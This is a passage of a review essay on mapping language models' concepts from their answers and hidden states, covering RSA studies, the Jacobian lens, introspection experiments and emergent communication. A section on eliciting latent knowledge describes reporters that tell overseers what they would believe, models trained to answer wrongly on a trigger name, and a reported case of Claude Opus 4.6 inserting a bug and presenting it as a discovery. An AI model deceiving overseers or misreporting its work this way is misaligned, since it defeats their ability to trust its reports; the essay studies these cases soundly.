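Psychologists can compare the names people use with the way they sort photographs, but they can't record the concepts themselves. Researchers who study a language model with published weights can record its hidden states as well as its answers, so they can map its concepts from each and measure how well the two maps agree.

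Much of the research on concepts in language models asks a different question, which is whether a model's answers or hidden states match the judgments of people. Even if both do, the answers may reveal little about the hidden states. Let a be the correlation between the answers and human judgments, and b the correlation between the hidden states and human judgments. The correlation between the answers and the hidden states can then be as low as

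ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If a language model's answers and its hidden states each have a correlation of 0.7 with human judgments, the correlation between the answers and the hidden states could still be as low as about −0.02. For example, the answers might reflect what people think objects are for, while the hidden states reflect what people think objects are made of.

### From answers to a map

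Researchers often compare such maps using representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues described in 2008 for brain research. RSA tests for second-order isomorphism, which means that the same pairs of words are similar in both maps. We can't directly compare a tally of answers with a hidden state, which may contain several thousand numbers, but we can use either to work out how similar two words are.

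To draw the map from answers, researchers give the model many words, called cues, and count how often it gives each response to each cue. Some responses turn up after almost any cue, so researchers often weight the counts by positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI). For cue i and response j,

PPMI(i, j) = max(0, log(P(j | i) / P(j))),

where P(j | i) is the share of responses to cue i that are j, and P(j) is the share of responses to all cues that are j. A response that is no more common after this cue than in general gets a weight of zero.

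Each cue now has a vector of weights. The similarity between two cues is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The cosine is 1 if the two cues have weights in the same proportions, and 0 if they share no weighted responses.

Suppose a model responds to "dog", "wolf" and "mug" as follows. The weights, in brackets, use logarithms to base 2.

| Response | Share for all cues | "dog" | "wolf" | "mug" |
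|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fur" | 5% | 40% (3) | 40% (3) | 0% (0) |
| "leash" | 5% | 40% (3) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |
| "forest" | 5% | 0% (0) | 40% (3) | 0% (0) |
| "kitchen" | 5% | 10% (1) | 0% (0) | 80% (4) |
| "water" | 20% | 10% (0) | 20% (0) | 20% (0) |

"Dog" and "wolf" share the response "fur", so their similarity is (3 × 3) / (√19 × √18), or 0.49. "Dog" and "mug" share "kitchen", but their similarity is only 0.23 because "kitchen" has little weight for "dog". "Wolf" and "mug" have a similarity of 0. They both led to "water" a fifth of the time, but the average cue did too, so "water" has no weight for either.

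To draw the map from hidden states, researchers run the model on text containing each word, take the hidden states at that word, and compute the cosine between those of each pair of words. Suppose the cosines are 0.70 for "dog" and "wolf", 0.30 for "dog" and "mug", and 0.20 for "wolf" and "mug". RSA correlates the two maps' lists of similarities, here (0.49, 0.23, 0) and (0.70, 0.30, 0.20). The correlation is 0.96, so the maps have nearly the same shape even though the numbers differ. If the hidden-state cosines were instead 0.30 for "dog" and "wolf" and 0.70 for "dog" and "mug", the correlation would be only 0.16. Three pairs are too few for a real test, but 5,000 words give nearly 12.5 million pairs.

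### Eight models and 5,000 nouns

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues used this method in *From Associations to Activations* (2026) to compare language models' answers with the models' hidden states. They tested eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. All eight did two tasks with the same 5,000 common English nouns, for more than 17.5 million trials in total.

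In the forced-choice task, the model saw a cue and 16 other nouns, and had to pick the two most closely related to the cue. For each cue, the researchers shuffled the other 4,999 nouns and divided them among 313 trials, so each noun appeared with the cue once. In the free-association task, the model saw only the cue and produced five words. The researchers ran this task 126 times per cue, which gave them 630 responses, about as many as the 626 from forced choice.

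The researchers recorded hidden states for each noun in four contexts. One was a set of 50 ordinary sentences, whose hidden states they averaged, and the others were a question about the word's meaning and the instructions for each of the two tasks. A transformer's hidden states tend to point in similar directions, which can make unrelated words look alike, so they subtracted the average vector before computing similarities.

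They also compared the hidden states with three maps that didn't use the model's answers. One came from FastText, a published set of word vectors that assigns each word a single fixed vector, and another from BERT, an older language model. The third was a consensus map, which averaged the hidden-state similarities of the seven other models. These are the mean correlations with a model's own hidden-state map, across all models, layers and contexts:

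| Map | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Consensus of the seven other models | .74 |
| The model's forced choices | .43 |
| FastText | .20 |
| The model's free associations | .18 |
| BERT | .11 |

Forced choice recovers some of a model's internal structure. Schiekiera and colleagues point out that it achieves about 58% of the consensus map's correlation with hidden-state similarity without access to any hidden states. The gap is larger in terms of variance explained, which is the square of the correlation. Forced choice accounts for about 18% of the variance in hidden-state similarity, about a third of the roughly 55% that the consensus map accounts for.

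Free association did no better than FastText, which uses no information about the particular model. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute its poor result to the form of the data. Forced choice makes the model compare each cue with the whole vocabulary, which provides plenty of evidence about any two cues. In free association, a model gave only about 22 different responses to each cue on average, and many pairs of cues had few responses in common. The gap between the tasks was widest for abstract nouns, such as those for feelings and thoughts, and narrower for plants, animals and food.

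The two tasks were almost equally good at finding a noun's closest neighbours. On average, the five nearest nouns on the forced-choice map included 20% of the five nearest in the hidden states, compared with 18% for free association and 51% for the consensus map. The advantage of forced choice therefore comes mostly from the broad layout of the map, such as the distance between animals and kitchenware. Neither task recovers much of the fine detail needed to tell whether a model separates two very similar animals.

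The internal similarity map also depends on how researchers record it, so a model has no single map against which to compare its answers. The mean correlation with forced choice was .35 for hidden states averaged over ordinary sentences and .46 for those recorded during either task's instructions. The correlation peaked about 72% of the way through the network's layers with ordinary sentences, but about 30% of the way through when the text focused on the word itself. For individual models, the mean across layers ranged from .08 (Qwen2.5 7B with ordinary sentences) to .55 (Gemma 2 9B with the forced-choice instructions).

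### How much is specific to the model?

A correlation of .43 could come entirely from things that every language model learns, such as that dogs are more like wolves than like mugs. To find out how much was specific to the model they questioned, Schiekiera and colleagues built a linear formula that predicted its hidden-state similarities from the other maps. They fitted the formula on pairs of 4,000 nouns and tested it on pairs of the remaining 1,000.

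With FastText, BERT and the consensus map, the formula explained .569 of the variance in the hidden-state similarities of the unseen nouns. Adding the model's own answers from both tasks raised this to .587, a gain of .018. Schiekiera and colleagues report a gain of .022 from forced choice and .002 from free association. The total gain might be smaller than the gain from forced choice alone because an extra predictor can make results on unseen words slightly worse. In a second analysis, which skips subtracting the average vector, the total gain is instead larger than the separate gains. It is .010, from .493 to .503, while the reported gains are only .004 from forced choice and almost nothing from free association. The paper doesn't explain either mismatch. The gain is small by any of these figures, although it reached .159 for Gemma 2 9B with ordinary sentences.

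Most of what a model's answers reveal about its similarity map is common to all eight models. An observer could predict which nouns a model treats as similar more accurately by averaging the hidden states of the other seven models than by asking that model 1.5 million forced-choice questions.

The 2% is only what the answers add once the consensus map is available. The answers contain more of the model's map than that, because they also include the part it shares with the consensus, which an observer who has only the answers can use too. But the observer can't tell from the shared part whether this model is unusual. A consensus of ordinary models would be a poor guide to an agent with strange concepts, which people would most want to question. All eight models here are transformers that learned largely from human text, and an agent that learned in some other way might have a map much less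 like the consensus.

The agreement among models fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different minds arrive at similar concepts, but the models may also agree because they learned from similar text. Some of the agreement also seems to depend on the prompt. The mean correlation with the consensus was .57 for ordinary sentences and about .80 in the other three contexts, where every model processed each noun in the same short text.

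A model's answers can identify it. Schiekiera and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of the eight models had produced the similarities for a given cue. It was right 99.96% of the time for forced choice and 58.7% for free association, compared with 12.5% for guessing in both cases. This is consistent with the tiny gain in the regression, because a model can have distinctive habits of answering that have little to do with its hidden-state similarities.

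Schiekiera and colleagues list several limits. They tested only common English nouns, and the forced-choice results may depend on how many candidates the researchers present at once and how they group them. The study is also correlational, so it can't show that the measured hidden states caused the answers. They suggest altering hidden states to see whether the choices change as expected. They also propose using forced choice on closed models, whose hidden states outsiders can't record. This proposal is reasonable, but eight models of at most 14 billion parameters are weak evidence about how well it would work on a much larger one.

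Starting with a list of nouns imposes another limit. The agent that says "gar" for both dogs and wolves would have only one place for "gar" on its map, however many trials it completed.

### Agreement with people

Other studies compare the maps with human judgments. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested 77 open models on 128 concepts from THINGS, a database of 1,854 kinds of object. Each model answered 35,000 questions such as whether a banjo or a car is more similar to a lion. The researchers used the answers to place the concepts in a 30-dimensional space, so that concepts chosen as similar were close together. Placing n concepts in d dimensions takes roughly n·d·log₂(n) answers, or about 26,900 here.

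The human map came from 12,340 people, who had looked at three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. Studdiford and colleagues rotated, shifted and rescaled each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then calculated

R² = 1 − (remaining squared error / total variation in the human map).

R² ranged from .025 for GPT-J 6B, released in 2021, to .492 for Qwen2.5 14B Instruct. The best predictor of a high R² was instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests. With tuning, R² rose from .104 to .459 for Qwen2.5 7B and from .143 to .460 for Gemma 3 27B. There were exceptions, such as Falcon 7B, which fell from .175 to .103.

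Studdiford and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning brings a model's representations closer to those of humans. They may be right, but their only evidence is the models' answers, so they can't separate a change in a model's concepts from a change in how well it reports them. A model without instruction tuning may have much the same concepts and be bad at answering the question. The researchers had good reasons to rely on answers, since this method lets people and models do similar tasks, and nobody has a general rule for choosing which hidden states to compare across different kinds of model.

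A more capable model does not necessarily match people better. GPT-5.4 matched people less well than some open models that did much worse on standard benchmarks, while the old FastText vectors did surprisingly well. Models matched people better on concrete objects and typical members of a category, and less well on words with several meanings.

Researchers have also used 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices to derive 66 interpretable dimensions, such as how metallic or artificial an object is. In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues reported that similar dimensions emerge from the judgments of multimodal models, which process images as well as text. E, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* that multimodal models still fall short in predicting which object people will pick, and they try to close this gap through training.

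For each human choice, E and colleagues removed each of the 66 dimensions in turn to find which one most affected the predicted choice. They then had a language model write a reason for the choice based on that dimension, and trained models from the Qwen3-VL family on the choices and reasons together. The trained models correctly predicted between 56.2% and 57.0% of about 454,000 human choices they hadn't seen, where guessing would give 33%. E and colleagues say that this teaches a model why people choose as they do. It at least teaches the model to give human-sounding reasons, so those reasons are no longer independent evidence of how the model divides up the world. E and colleagues also used brain scans to show that the models' hidden states had become more similar to people's brain activity. However, before mapping the changes, they treated all decreases in similarity as noise and set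 them almost to zero.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, mapped models' concepts using hidden states instead of answers. They used a reverse-dictionary task, in which a model reads a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and has to supply the word. They recorded the hidden state that encodes each description, mainly in Llama 3 70B, and compared the similarities between these states with human judgments.

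Llama's hidden states had a correlation of .776 with people's ratings of word pairs and predicted 52.4% of human odd-one-out choices, compared with .464 and 43.5% for FastText. This is good evidence that Llama's internal map resembles the human one in important ways, but it isn't evidence that anyone could recover the map from Llama's answers.

Descriptions can help researchers find concepts that have no names. A researcher could give the agent with the word "gar" separate descriptions of a dog and a wolf, and each would have its own place on the map.

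### Does the map change with the question?

If an agent's answers reflect one conceptual structure, different tasks should produce similar estimates of it. In 2023 Siddharth Suresh, Timothy Rogers and colleagues reported that their estimates of people's conceptual structure were much the same whichever task they used, while their estimates for the language models they tested varied from task to task. On that evidence, the models had no single conceptual structure that could be recovered from their words.

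Later work weakens this conclusion but does not overturn it. Studdiford and colleagues, whose team includes Suresh and Rogers, found models that matched people fairly well, but each model did only one kind of task. Schiekiera and colleagues compared two tasks and found that the resulting maps agreed with the same hidden states to very different degrees. If they are right that free association produces sparser data, two tasks can disagree even when the model has a stable internal map. The 2023 results might therefore reflect weak measurements as well as incoherent models.

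Xu and colleagues found such stability inside Llama 3 70B, at least within one task. They varied the number of worked examples the model read before each description, and compared its hidden-state maps with the map it formed after 120 examples. The correlation was .80 after one example and .97 after 24. Accuracy at naming the described concept rose too, from 79.5% to 89.5%. Across numbers of examples, accuracy and agreement with the 120-example map correlated at .976, although this may only mean that extra examples improve both. Among the 67 models they tested, the more accurate ones had more similar maps, which fits the strong consensus that Schiekiera and colleagues found.

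Xu and colleagues gave Llama a description paired with an arbitrary label, such as a random string, and then asked it which word fit the same description. With no other examples, Llama copied the label. As they added other descriptions paired with the right words, it increasingly gave the right word instead. An observer who had seen only the first answer would have badly underestimated what the model could work out from the description.

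Some researchers treat consistent answers as evidence that they have recovered a language model's world model. In *Vector Ontologies as an LLM world view extraction method*, Rothenfusser and Blando (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to place 50 music genres on eight scales used by Spotify, including energy, tempo and danceability. They divided each scale into six ranges, which gave 6⁸ (about 1.7 million) possible positions. They worded the request for each genre in 47 ways, such as "Play me jazz songs" and "I'm feeling jazz".

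The 47 requests produced an average of 12.5 different positions per genre. The mean distance between the positions for a genre was 0.20, compared with 1.08 for positions chosen at random. Rothenfusser and Blando conclude that they have extracted part of the model's internal world model, and report that the positions match Spotify's data well.

Random positions are a weak comparison, because a model that put every genre in the same place would look perfectly consistent. GPT-4o-mini did separate some genres, such as classical music and metal, but the distance between different genres would have been a more informative comparison. The study also didn't examine hidden states, and the researchers chose the eight scales, so the answers show that the model can describe music in Spotify's terms but not that it organises music that way itself.

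*Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) shows that consistent answers can prove little. The task comes from a board game in which a player has to hint at a secret pair of objects by choosing from a fixed list of descriptions. For a grapefruit and a tap, "about the size of a football" fits best. "About the size of a chicken egg" fits less well but makes the pair easier to identify, because fewer of the other objects are that size. Huynh used human ratings to calculate how well each description fits and how much it would help a listener who takes it literally.

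Huynh gave each of seven small Qwen3 and OLMo 2 models 125 such puzzles twice, with the options in a different order the second time. Scoring the choices in three ways gave 21 sets of results. In all 21, the model repeated its choice more often than its general preference for certain options would explain, so the choices depended on the objects. But in eight sets, the choices were not reliably more helpful to a listener than random ones, and in five they described the objects worse than random choices. Across the 21 sets, the correlation between consistency and how far the choices' helpfulness was from random was only .30.

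The form of the question also mattered. When the model had to answer with the letter of an option, its choices showed no measurable sensitivity to the objects. The study used only 125 puzzles, so results it couldn't distinguish from chance may still differ from chance. Huynh has also not yet tested people on the same task.

These results count against treating consistency as a sign that a model understands a task. They are more ambiguous for an observer who wants to learn the model's own concepts, because human ratings determine which choices count as good. A model that consistently makes unhelpful choices may be following something trivial in the wording, or it may group objects by size in a way that people don't. Huynh's analysis rules out fixed preferences for certain options and for certain positions in the list, but it doesn't show what the models were responding to.

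## Where do an artificial agent's words and internal representations come apart?

Researchers can recover part of the map in a language model's hidden states from its choices among nouns, and they might recover more with better questions. But better questions may not remove some mismatches between an agent's words and its internal representations. An agent can write fluently about something it models badly, use information that it doesn't put into words, or give the answer its listener would expect. Agents that invent their own language may also have words for distinctions that no observer thought to look for.

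### Fluency without a matching model

In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) consider it a fallacy to assume, as people tend to, that a person or machine that talks coherently at length must know a good deal and think clearly. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional linguistic competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. Someone with formal competence writes "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep", with a plural verb despite the nearby singular noun, and knows that "a beautiful five days" is good English although "a days" isn't. Functional competence also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, a grasp of the current situation and an understanding of other people. The distinction rests on evidence that human brains handle language separately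 from most other thought.

Learning to predict text could produce formal competence without much functional competence. Every sentence in the training data is evidence about grammar, but a network can continue many of them plausibly without a good model of what they describe. GPT-2, a model from 2019, continued the phrase "The meaning of life is" with grammatical sentences that referred to "those characteristics" without having mentioned any. In early 2024, Mahowald and colleagues judged that language models were close to human level in formal competence in English, but that functional competence was patchy and improved less reliably with scale.

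The gap has since narrowed a great deal. Models released in 2025 and 2026 are far better at mathematics, programming and questions that take several steps, partly because developers train them directly on such tasks. For example, Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers nearly all of one set of two-step factual questions without writing down the intermediate step.

Such a model can remain fluent even when its reasoning is impaired. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a set of internal representations in Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to words it might say, and removed the ten most active ones at each token across a range of layers. Accuracy on the two-step puzzles fell almost to zero, but the model could still judge whether sentences were grammatical, classify sentiment and find answers in a passage about as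 well as before. It also predicted most ordinary text much as usual. Where its predictions did change, it had typically lost track of something in the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper. It then continued with plausible but generic text, so someone reading a few sentences could easily have missed the damage.

The altered model did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer immediately, presumably because the text stored intermediate results that the model could no longer store internally.

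### Information that stays out of the words

To find the representations that the model could readily put into words, Gurnee and colleagues measured how its hidden states affect what it says later. Let h(t) be the hidden state at a given layer and token position t, and h_final(t′) the last layer's hidden state at the same position or a later one. For each layer they calculated a matrix,

J = the average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t),

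over many positions in 1,000 prompts. They call the technique the Jacobian lens. If u is the vector that the network uses to score the token "spider" at the end of its calculation, then v = Jᵀu is the lens vector for "spider". Adding a small vector d to the hidden state changes the token's score by roughly v · d on average, so v is the direction that most increases the model's tendency to say "spider", now or later. The averaging matters because a representation might lead to a word in one unusual context without being generally available for speech.

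Only about 25 lens vectors are noticeably active at once. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of hidden states that a small number of these vectors can add up to.

The lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output, so altering them predictably changes that output. More surprisingly, the model also uses them to reason. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the vector for "spider" becomes active, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the hidden states, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

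The researchers also measured the model's whole representation of a concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder outside it. They swapped each part separately while the model either named something it had chosen, such as a sport, or answered a two-step question. A swap in the naming task succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs, but a swap in the two-step task succeeded only if the new answer was the most likely one.

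| Task | Variance inside the J-space | Success with the inside part | Success with the outside part | Outside part, with the J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answering a two-step question | 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

Most of what the hidden states contain about a concept thus lies outside the part the model reports from, but the model does use some of it. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar for eight passages.

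In a second experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued text with line breaks at a fixed width, a task that requires keeping track of how many characters are in the line. While the model was just writing, numbers were almost entirely absent from the J-space. They appeared when the researchers asked how long a line was, and the model correctly answered "46". Changing every count in the forties to one in the sixties changed the answer to "65" but did not affect where the model broke its lines.

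These results complicate learning about an agent by asking it questions. The model answered the line-length question correctly, so the information was available, but the question itself brought it into the J-space. The answer also relied on a different representation from the one that controlled the line breaks. If the two disagreed, as they did after the swap, the model's answer would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

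The lens provides only one vector per token, so a concept without a single-token name may not appear, or may appear only in fragments, as when "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection". The word "gar" would have the same vector whether the agent meant a dog or a wolf. The readout is also an unordered list, so it might contain "dog", "wolf" and "chase" without showing which animal was chasing the other. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that they can't make sense of some readouts.

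At Anthropic's invitation, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) assess the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One contributor, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, reproduced the core results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, so they are probably not peculiar to Claude. He accepts that the model has some kind of working memory for intermediate results, but he does not accept every claim about its properties, and he doubts that its concepts correspond one-to-one with tokens. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors suggest that the real working memory might contain separate representations for a dog that does something and a dog that has something done to it. If so, the J-space only approximates that memory.

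### Saying what the listener would believe

Even when a model represents a fact in a form it can report, training may teach it to say something else. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show. The system's developers add another part, the reporter, and train it to use the predictor's hidden states to answer questions about the vault.

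The developers want a direct translator, which reads off whether the diamond is there and reports that. They may instead get a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that belief.

| What happens | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Yes | Yes |
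| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | No | Yes |

People can correctly label the training examples in the top two rows, and both reporters answer those correctly. If an example like the last one gets into the training data, people will label it "yes", and training will reward the human simulator for a wrong answer. This is underdetermination again, made worse because the labels favour the wrong reporter exactly when people are mistaken. Penalising complicated reporters may not help, because simulating a person might be simpler than translating an unfamiliar world model. The predictor might also have no representation that corresponds neatly to "the diamond is in the vault", and then it isn't clear what a direct translator should output.

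The diamond is a thought experiment, but researchers can deliberately create a smaller version of the problem. In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Classifiers applied to the models' middle layers could usually still recover the correct answer when the models gave the wrong one. The experiment shows that a model can compute one answer and output another, although this case was easier than the one Christiano and his co-authors worry about because the researchers knew the correct answers.

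An agent's words and internal representations can also differ without deliberate training. Gurnee and colleagues describe a test where Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, inserted one and decided to present it as a discovery. Their lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan and "fake" as it wrote that it would add the bug, before its text mentioned any deception. These readouts come from a few selected transcripts, and the words in them are open to interpretation, but here the readout accurately described what the model was doing.

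A model can also give a conventional answer without apparent deceit. Dehaene and colleagues mention Anthropic's earlier finding that a model's account of how it adds has little to do with how it actually adds. In that 2025 study, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum along one path and working out the last digit along another. When asked to explain, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had learned to add and to describe addition from different parts of its training, and nothing required the two to agree. The reasoning a model writes before an answer is likewise an unreliable record of how it got there.

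### Do models' self-descriptions track their hidden states?

A conversation alone can't show whether a model is reporting its own state or making something up. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore changed the state and checked whether the model's description changed too. To get a representation of capital letters, for example, he recorded hidden states for text in capitals and subtracted the hidden states for a control text. He then added the difference to the model's hidden states while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

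Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything from which it could have guessed the concept. Opus 4 and 4.1, the best models tested, detected and named injected concepts about 20% of the time when the injection was in the most suitable layer and at the right strength. Lindsey stresses that the models still failed most of the time, and that some details in the successful reports, such as calling the thought "overly intense", may have been made up.

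Lindsey proposes that a self-description counts as introspective only under these conditions:

- It is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes.
- That dependence is internal, so the model isn't just drawing conclusions from its own earlier words.
- The model represents the fact that it is in that state, rather than simply turning the state into words.

The last condition rules out a model that outputs "I am thinking about love" merely because someone has made it more likely to output "love". Lindsey has only indirect evidence that the models meet this condition. In one test, he put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it didn't belong. The model normally described the word as an accident. When he also added a representation of bread to the hidden states from before the reply, the model described the word as intentional. Its account of its intentions therefore depended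 on its earlier hidden states as well as on the text, though Lindsey had put the supposed intention into those states himself.

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), experimenters inject a concept into the model during the first turn of a conversation and stop before the second, when they ask about it. The transcript is the same whether or not they inject anything, which makes it harder for the model to rely on its words. Injecting concept vectors still shifted the model's answers by 21.1 percentage points on average, compared with 0.24 points for random noise of the same size. The paper's explanation is that the injected representation persists and later processing reads it, which needn't involve any representation of having a thought. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports an injection and others that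 influence where in the text it reports one.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the injection experiment with lens vectors, and Sonnet 4.5 reported the concept in most trials. They then disabled the 1% of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens) that were best at carrying J-space content. The rate of reports fell from 0.54 to 0.09, while disabling random heads didn't lower it. So some hidden states do affect how the model describes itself, and they seem to belong to the same small set of representations that it uses for silent reasoning.

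The evidence on other kinds of self-knowledge is less consistent. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour, which suggests it had some private information. But when Song and colleagues asked models in 2025 whether sentences were grammatical, each model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than those of other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

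These experiments are also limited as a way to infer concepts, because they only test whether a model can report that one familiar concept is active at a given moment. A model could pass every time and still be unable to say how it divides up animals, since the boundary between two concepts doesn't become active for the model to notice. Self-descriptions also depend on training. Some of the older Claude models that Lindsey tested were reluctant to take part, and versions trained to avoid refusals did better, so a model that reports nothing may have learned not to talk about itself.

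### Languages that agents invent

Training on human text pushes language models to use words roughly as people do. Researchers in emergent communication remove that pressure by having neural networks develop their own signals. In a typical game, a sender sees two pictures and is told which is the target. It sends a symbol to a receiver, which sees the same pictures and has to choose the target. Both are rewarded when the receiver is right.

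Researchers often describe the resulting languages by their topographic similarity, a measure Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby introduced in 2006. It is the correlation, over all pairs of items, between how far apart two meanings are and how far apart their messages are. For coloured shapes, for example, the distance between two meanings could be the number of features that differ, and the distance between two messages the number of letters that differ.

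| Meaning | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | ax | ax |
| red square | ay | by |
| blue circle | bx | ay |
| blue square | by | bx |

In language A, the first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape. The distance between messages matches the distance between the coloured shapes they describe for all six pairs, so topographic similarity is 1. In language B, topographic similarity is −0.5. The messages for the red circle and the blue square share a letter even though the two differ in both colour and shape, and the messages for the two red shapes share no letter. Both languages give each coloured shape its own message, so agents could play the game perfectly with either.

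Topographic similarity, like representational similarity analysis, compares two sets of pairwise distances, so the result depends on how those distances are defined. If a researcher measures the distance between objects by counting differences in colour and shape, the score may be low because the agents' messages are disorganised or because they are organised by something other than colour and shape.

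In 2018, Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni examined agents' internal representations to find out what their symbols meant. The agents played a communication game with photographs of familiar objects. Earlier work had suggested that symbols in this game might come to stand for categories such as animals or vehicles. Bouchacourt and Baroni used representational similarity analysis to compare the sender's and receiver's representations with each other and with the original images. As the agents learned to communicate, their representations became almost perfectly aligned with each other but did not capture the kinds of object in the photographs. Agents trained on photographs could even play the game successfully with images of random noise, which contain no objects.

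This happened because the rules of the game only require the agents to tell two pictures apart, using any difference that both can detect. To succeed, they needed a shared way of comparing images, but it didn't have to include the concept of a dog. The symbols may even have reflected the agents' own internal categories reasonably well, but an observer who took one to mean "dog" would have made the same mistake as Nissani's human and ant.

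Later work has shown that the structure of an invented language depends on what the agents need it for. In 2020 Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found that agents could describe new combinations of features without a compositional language, in which separate symbols stand for separate features. But new agents learned more compositional languages more easily. In 2021 Jesse Mu and Noah Goodman had agents communicate about whole sets of objects, so the agents could not simply describe a difference between two particular pictures, and the resulting languages were more systematic. The best way to understand such a language may therefore be to find out what the agents had to accomplish with it.

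### Evidence for shared concepts

Several other findings count in favour of reading concepts from language. They suggest that a model shares some concepts across the languages it speaks, whereas we might expect separate concepts for each language if words and concepts were only loosely connected. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English words "big" and "bigger" became active in the J-space before the model answered in Chinese. Replacing those words with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku had also found that the model used some of the same internal features for smallness and opposites in English, French and Chinese.

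If a model has a single conceptual structure behind several languages, an observer could compare its answers across languages to separate a concept from the quirks of one vocabulary. But the lens's English labels don't prove that the model thinks in English, because the lens can only name concepts with tokens, and many of a model's tokens are English words. In Qwen, Nanda found Chinese characters meaning roughly "what does this mean" that became active on ambiguous sentences.

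Models trained on images and models trained on text also form similarly structured representations. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues compared 14 vision models with 14 language models in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023). For each pair, they used some objects to fit a rotation from the vision model's representations of objects to the language model's representations of their names. They then tested the rotation on other objects, with 79,059 possible names. For the best pairs, a correct name was among the 100 nearest about 64% of the time, compared with less than 1% for their baselines. Larger language models generally did better.

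A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so this is good evidence of a second-order match between what one network learns from text and what another learns from images. But the match is fairly coarse, as is the match between models' answers and their hidden states. The ten nearest words included a correct name for at most about one object in five, and the researchers found that a neighbourhood of 100 words corresponds to a broad class of meanings.

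In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) apply the same idea to the Jacobian lens, so their maps show how representations affect a model's output. They compared 23 language models from five families on a scale where 1 means the same geometry and unrelated maps average 0. Models from different families scored 0.78 in late layers. The vectors that the models use to score words at the end reached only 0.64, so the agreement doesn't come only from the output vocabulary.

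Murphy and Brostow also moved concepts between models. They took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" in a Llama model trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to the part of another model that processes images. The second model then answered "elephant" when shown a photograph of a dog. They had fitted the rotation without using either word. Because the second model had learned from images paired with text, they also tested 19 image classifiers that had never processed any text. After they fitted a rotation using some class names, vectors from a language model could change the classifiers' predictions for other classes. The method also worked in the opposite direction.

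Even these classifiers learned from human concepts, because people had sorted their training images into 1,000 named categories. In the study by Li and colleagues, vision models that had learned only to fill in missing parts of images matched language models far better than chance, though less well than object classifiers did. Labels therefore can't explain all of the agreement.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026) review similar results for text, images, sound and brain recordings in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*. Some of the methods match two maps without any known pairs. In one small test with ten kinds of object, researchers tried all of the about 3.6 million ways to pair the images with the words and kept the one that best preserved the similarities. In the best case, this matched all ten correctly. The result is encouraging given Putnam's permutation argument, because it means similarity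 alone can sometimes be enough to match concepts with words, provided that both systems measure similarity in comparable ways.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that there is a common structure but deny that it must reflect reality at its most fundamental level. It might come from the algorithms that produce the representations, from how human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, where people collected all the data.

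## How could linguistic probes test whether a world picture is durable?

An observer who matches an agent's words to its concepts shows only that the match holds at the time of testing. It may no longer hold after the agent learns something, switches languages, takes on a role or goes through further training. This matters most for an agent with goals, because a goal stated in the agent's concepts can lose its meaning when those concepts change.

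### Goals that outlive their concepts

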